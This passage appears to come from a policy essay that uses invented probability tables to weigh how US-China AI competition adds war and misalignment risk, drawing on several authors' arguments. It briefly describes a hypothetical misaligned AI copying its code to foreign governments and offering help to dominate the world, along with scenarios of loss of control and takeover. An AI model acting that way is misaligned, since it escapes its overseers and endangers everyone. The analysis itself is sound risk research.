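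Ord estimated how much great-power war adds to the total risk by imagining a century in which the great powers all knew that they would not fight each other. He judged that the total, which he put at one in six, would fall by more than one percentage point. That is much higher than his figure of one in a thousand for nuclear war, because hostile governments also handle other dangers worse, including AI. The estimate is one person's judgement, and he made it before the present competition over AI began.

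### An invented example

The accounting is simple once the inputs are fixed. Let w be the chance of a catastrophic war during some period and m the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − w)(1 − m), so the chance of at least one is:

total = 1 − (1 − w)(1 − m)

The percentages in the next table are invented to show how the formula works.

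| | War (w) | Misalignment (m) | Total risk | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 1% | 8% | 8.9% | – |
| Competition affects only war | 3% | 8% | 10.8% | 1.8 points |
| Competition affects only misalignment | 1% | 12% | 12.9% | 4.0 points |
| Competition affects both | 3% | 12% | 14.6% | 5.7 points |

The separate effects add up to 5.8 points instead of 5.7 because a world that suffers both catastrophes counts only once in the total.

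In this example, competition triples the risk of war and raises the risk of misalignment by only half, yet misalignment accounts for about two-thirds of the added risk because it was the much larger danger to begin with. War would contribute more than misalignment only if competition raised its probability above about 5.3 per cent. Competition accounts for 5.7 points of the 14.6 per cent total risk, and the other 8.9 points would exist without it.

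People who disagree about misalignment will disagree about which effect matters more. In the next table, whose figures are also invented, competition always raises the risk of war from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

| Misalignment risk without and with competition | Total added risk | From misalignment alone | From war alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 2.5 points | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 8% and 12% | 5.7 points | 4.0 | 1.8 |
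| 90% and 96% | 6.0 points | 5.9 | 0.2 |

Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely should worry about the competition mainly because it raises the risk of war. That extra risk is almost irrelevant if misalignment is nearly certain, because misalignment would probably kill the same people anyway.

### If one danger changes the other

War and misalignment are not independent, but that alone has a limited effect on the total risk. Suppose competition leaves the risk of catastrophic war at 3 per cent and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 12 per cent. The total is 15 per cent if the two can never happen together, and 12 per cent if every catastrophic war happens in a world that also suffers a misalignment catastrophe. Any other overlap gives a total between these.

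A war's possible effect on how people build AI matters more, and even a war too small to count as a catastrophe could have such an effect. Fighting over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips and delay dangerous systems by years. It could also persuade both governments to hand more decisions to AI, keep their work secret and skip tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such a war, and the risk of misalignment is 12 per cent without one. If the war would lower that risk to 6 per cent, the average risk falls to 11.4 per cent. If it would raise the risk to 30 per cent, the average rises to 13.8 per cent. The possible increase seems more worrying, because haste can do harm by itself, whereas a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

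Misalignment could also cause a war. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a misaligned system might send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that received such an offer would have an unexpected new weapon, which would give its rivals a reason to attack it. If a nuclear war followed, it would have two causes, and it would be unclear where to count it in an estimate that separates war from misalignment.

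One danger can also increase as another decreases. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that learning that AI was unlikely to take over might make catastrophic misuse more likely. The same may be true of war, since a rival could fear an obedient superintelligence more than an unreliable one.

### Whether anyone could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the most extreme position on misalignment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot choose the goals of the systems they train, that a superintelligence built this way would wipe out humanity, and that no army could stop it. On this view, it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese laboratory builds one first.

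Their position is easier to test if m is split into the chance that somebody builds superintelligence and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The 8 per cent in the invented example could be a 50 per cent chance of building it and a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe afterwards. Competition might raise these to 60 and 20 per cent, which would make m 12 per cent. If catastrophe were 95 per cent likely however careful the builder was, competition could do little harm by making builders careless. It would still raise m from 47.5 to 57 per cent by raising the chance that somebody builds the system from 50 to 60 per cent.

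Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, enforced with strikes on data centres if necessary. Suppose a ban would cut the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 60 to 30 per cent, but enforcing it would add five points to the risk of catastrophic war. If disaster is 95 per cent likely once the system exists, the ban removes 28.5 points of misalignment risk, far more than the five it adds. If disaster is only 10 per cent likely, the ban removes three points and does more harm than good. Their willingness to use force therefore depends on a confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and developers could still shut down the present systems that broke the rules. Their weaker claim, that a country can win the race and still be destroyed by what it built, doesn't require a probability anywhere near 95 per cent.

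Fearon doubts that AI could enable a disarming strike and calls the usual definition of superintelligence a placeholder. But in his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he says he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. His argument therefore supports a lower estimate of w, at least for planned attacks, but gives little reason to change m. A nuclear arsenal deters governments because they have populations to lose, but a misaligned system might not care about any population.

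Fearon also describes a danger that neither column includes. He expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread so much distrust that societies can no longer act together. He thinks faster progress could make this worse, and that the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing it. If their rivalry stops them from cooperating, it adds a third kind of risk.

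Rendall and colleagues count three dangers of racing for each country: losing to its rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. The list is sensible for a government, but a defeat matters less for humanity as a whole because another country wins, unless the winner uses its power to kill or to rule forever. Rendall and colleagues give no probabilities, but they think loss of control could be far worse than the other two dangers. They also think only Washington is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence so far. If that is right, most of the added risk still lies ahead, and governments could avoid it.

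In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions. They treat war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home as successive barriers a country must get past to win. A country with a 90 per cent chance of clearing each one would have only a 73 per cent chance of clearing all three. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat a great power's armed forces should also expect it to be catastrophic if it escapes, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

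They also explain why a government might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States, and it considers all these outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would therefore build superintelligence.

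The example leaves out war. If building superintelligence also carried more than an 11 per cent risk of a war just as bad, the United States would do better to hold back. The same would be true if holding back cut the chance of China building it to less than 10 per cent. So the example supports racing only if racing is unlikely to provoke an attack and China is unlikely to hold back in return.

The claim that a race is self-defeating has two gaps. First, it is persuasive only to people who expect a decisive military advantage, and a government that wants market share could reject that premise and carry on. Second, concentrated power, one of the barriers in the argument, harms citizens more than their leaders. A president who expected to be one of the few people in charge of a superintelligence might not see it as a barrier.

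Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show how the case for racing weakens. They start with payoffs that match the beliefs of racing's supporters. They then lower the payoff when both countries race, because a race is risky. Finally, they lower the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| | Supporters' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
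|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. The reason given for doubting the prize is that the leader might need to be many generations ahead to win it, and a rival that can steal models would rarely fall that far behind. A sudden burst of AI-driven progress could create such a lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

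The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and the conclusion depends on racing alone being worth exactly as much as neither country racing. If racing alone were worth even slightly more than 3, a country would again do better by racing whatever its rival did. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction could be much worse than living under a dominant rival. If a race between both countries were worth less than 0, a country would do better to stay out even if its rival raced.

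### If alignment were solved

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Solving alignment would by itself prevent only one of these, a takeover by misaligned systems. A dictator could still misuse an obedient system, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, or a series of disruptions could bring down institutions faster than people could repair them. People might also hand over power gradually to systems that did what each user wanted, because anyone who refused would fall behind.

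In the invented example, suppose alignment research reduced m to zero but doubled the risk of war under competition, from 3 to 6 per cent, because a rival now had to fear a superintelligence that worked. The total risk would fall from 14.6 to 6 per cent. But without competition the total would be only 1 per cent, so competition would still add 5 percentage points, almost as much as before, now through war rather than misalignment.

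A solution also has to reach whoever builds the system. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety methods. They compare this to American officials sharing information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those locks cost little and don't weaken the weapons, but if a safe AI system took an extra year to build, a government that feared losing the race might decide not to build one even if it knew how.

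Permanent domination would become more likely if alignment were solved, because a government cannot rule the world with a system it does not control. Domination alone is not strictly a catastrophe, but anyone who thinks it should count as one can add a term for it to the formula. If the risk of war is 3 per cent, misalignment 12 per cent and permanent domination 5 per cent, and the three are independent, the total is about 19 per cent. But independence is a poor assumption, because whatever lowers the risk of misalignment tends to raise the risk of domination.

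### If the rivalry ended

In the invented example, removing the rivalry still leaves a risk of 8.9 per cent, about three-fifths of the original total. Most of that risk comes from misalignment, because companies would keep competing for customers and training methods would still produce unintended goals. Other pairs of nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Russia, could also go to war.

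Other developers could also take up the work. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few could compete with the leading companies now, but better algorithms may eventually let a small group build a dangerous system on ordinary hardware. If two developers each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be just under 10 per cent. With ten such developers, it would be about 40 per cent.

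The reduction in risk would also depend on how the rivalry ended. An agreement with reliable inspection could lower both dangers, because neither country would need to hurry or fear a sudden defeat. If China dropped out, the danger of war over AI would shrink, but American companies would still be racing each other. If the United States won so completely that nobody could challenge it, the world would depend on its restraint and on its ability to control the system that had made it so powerful.
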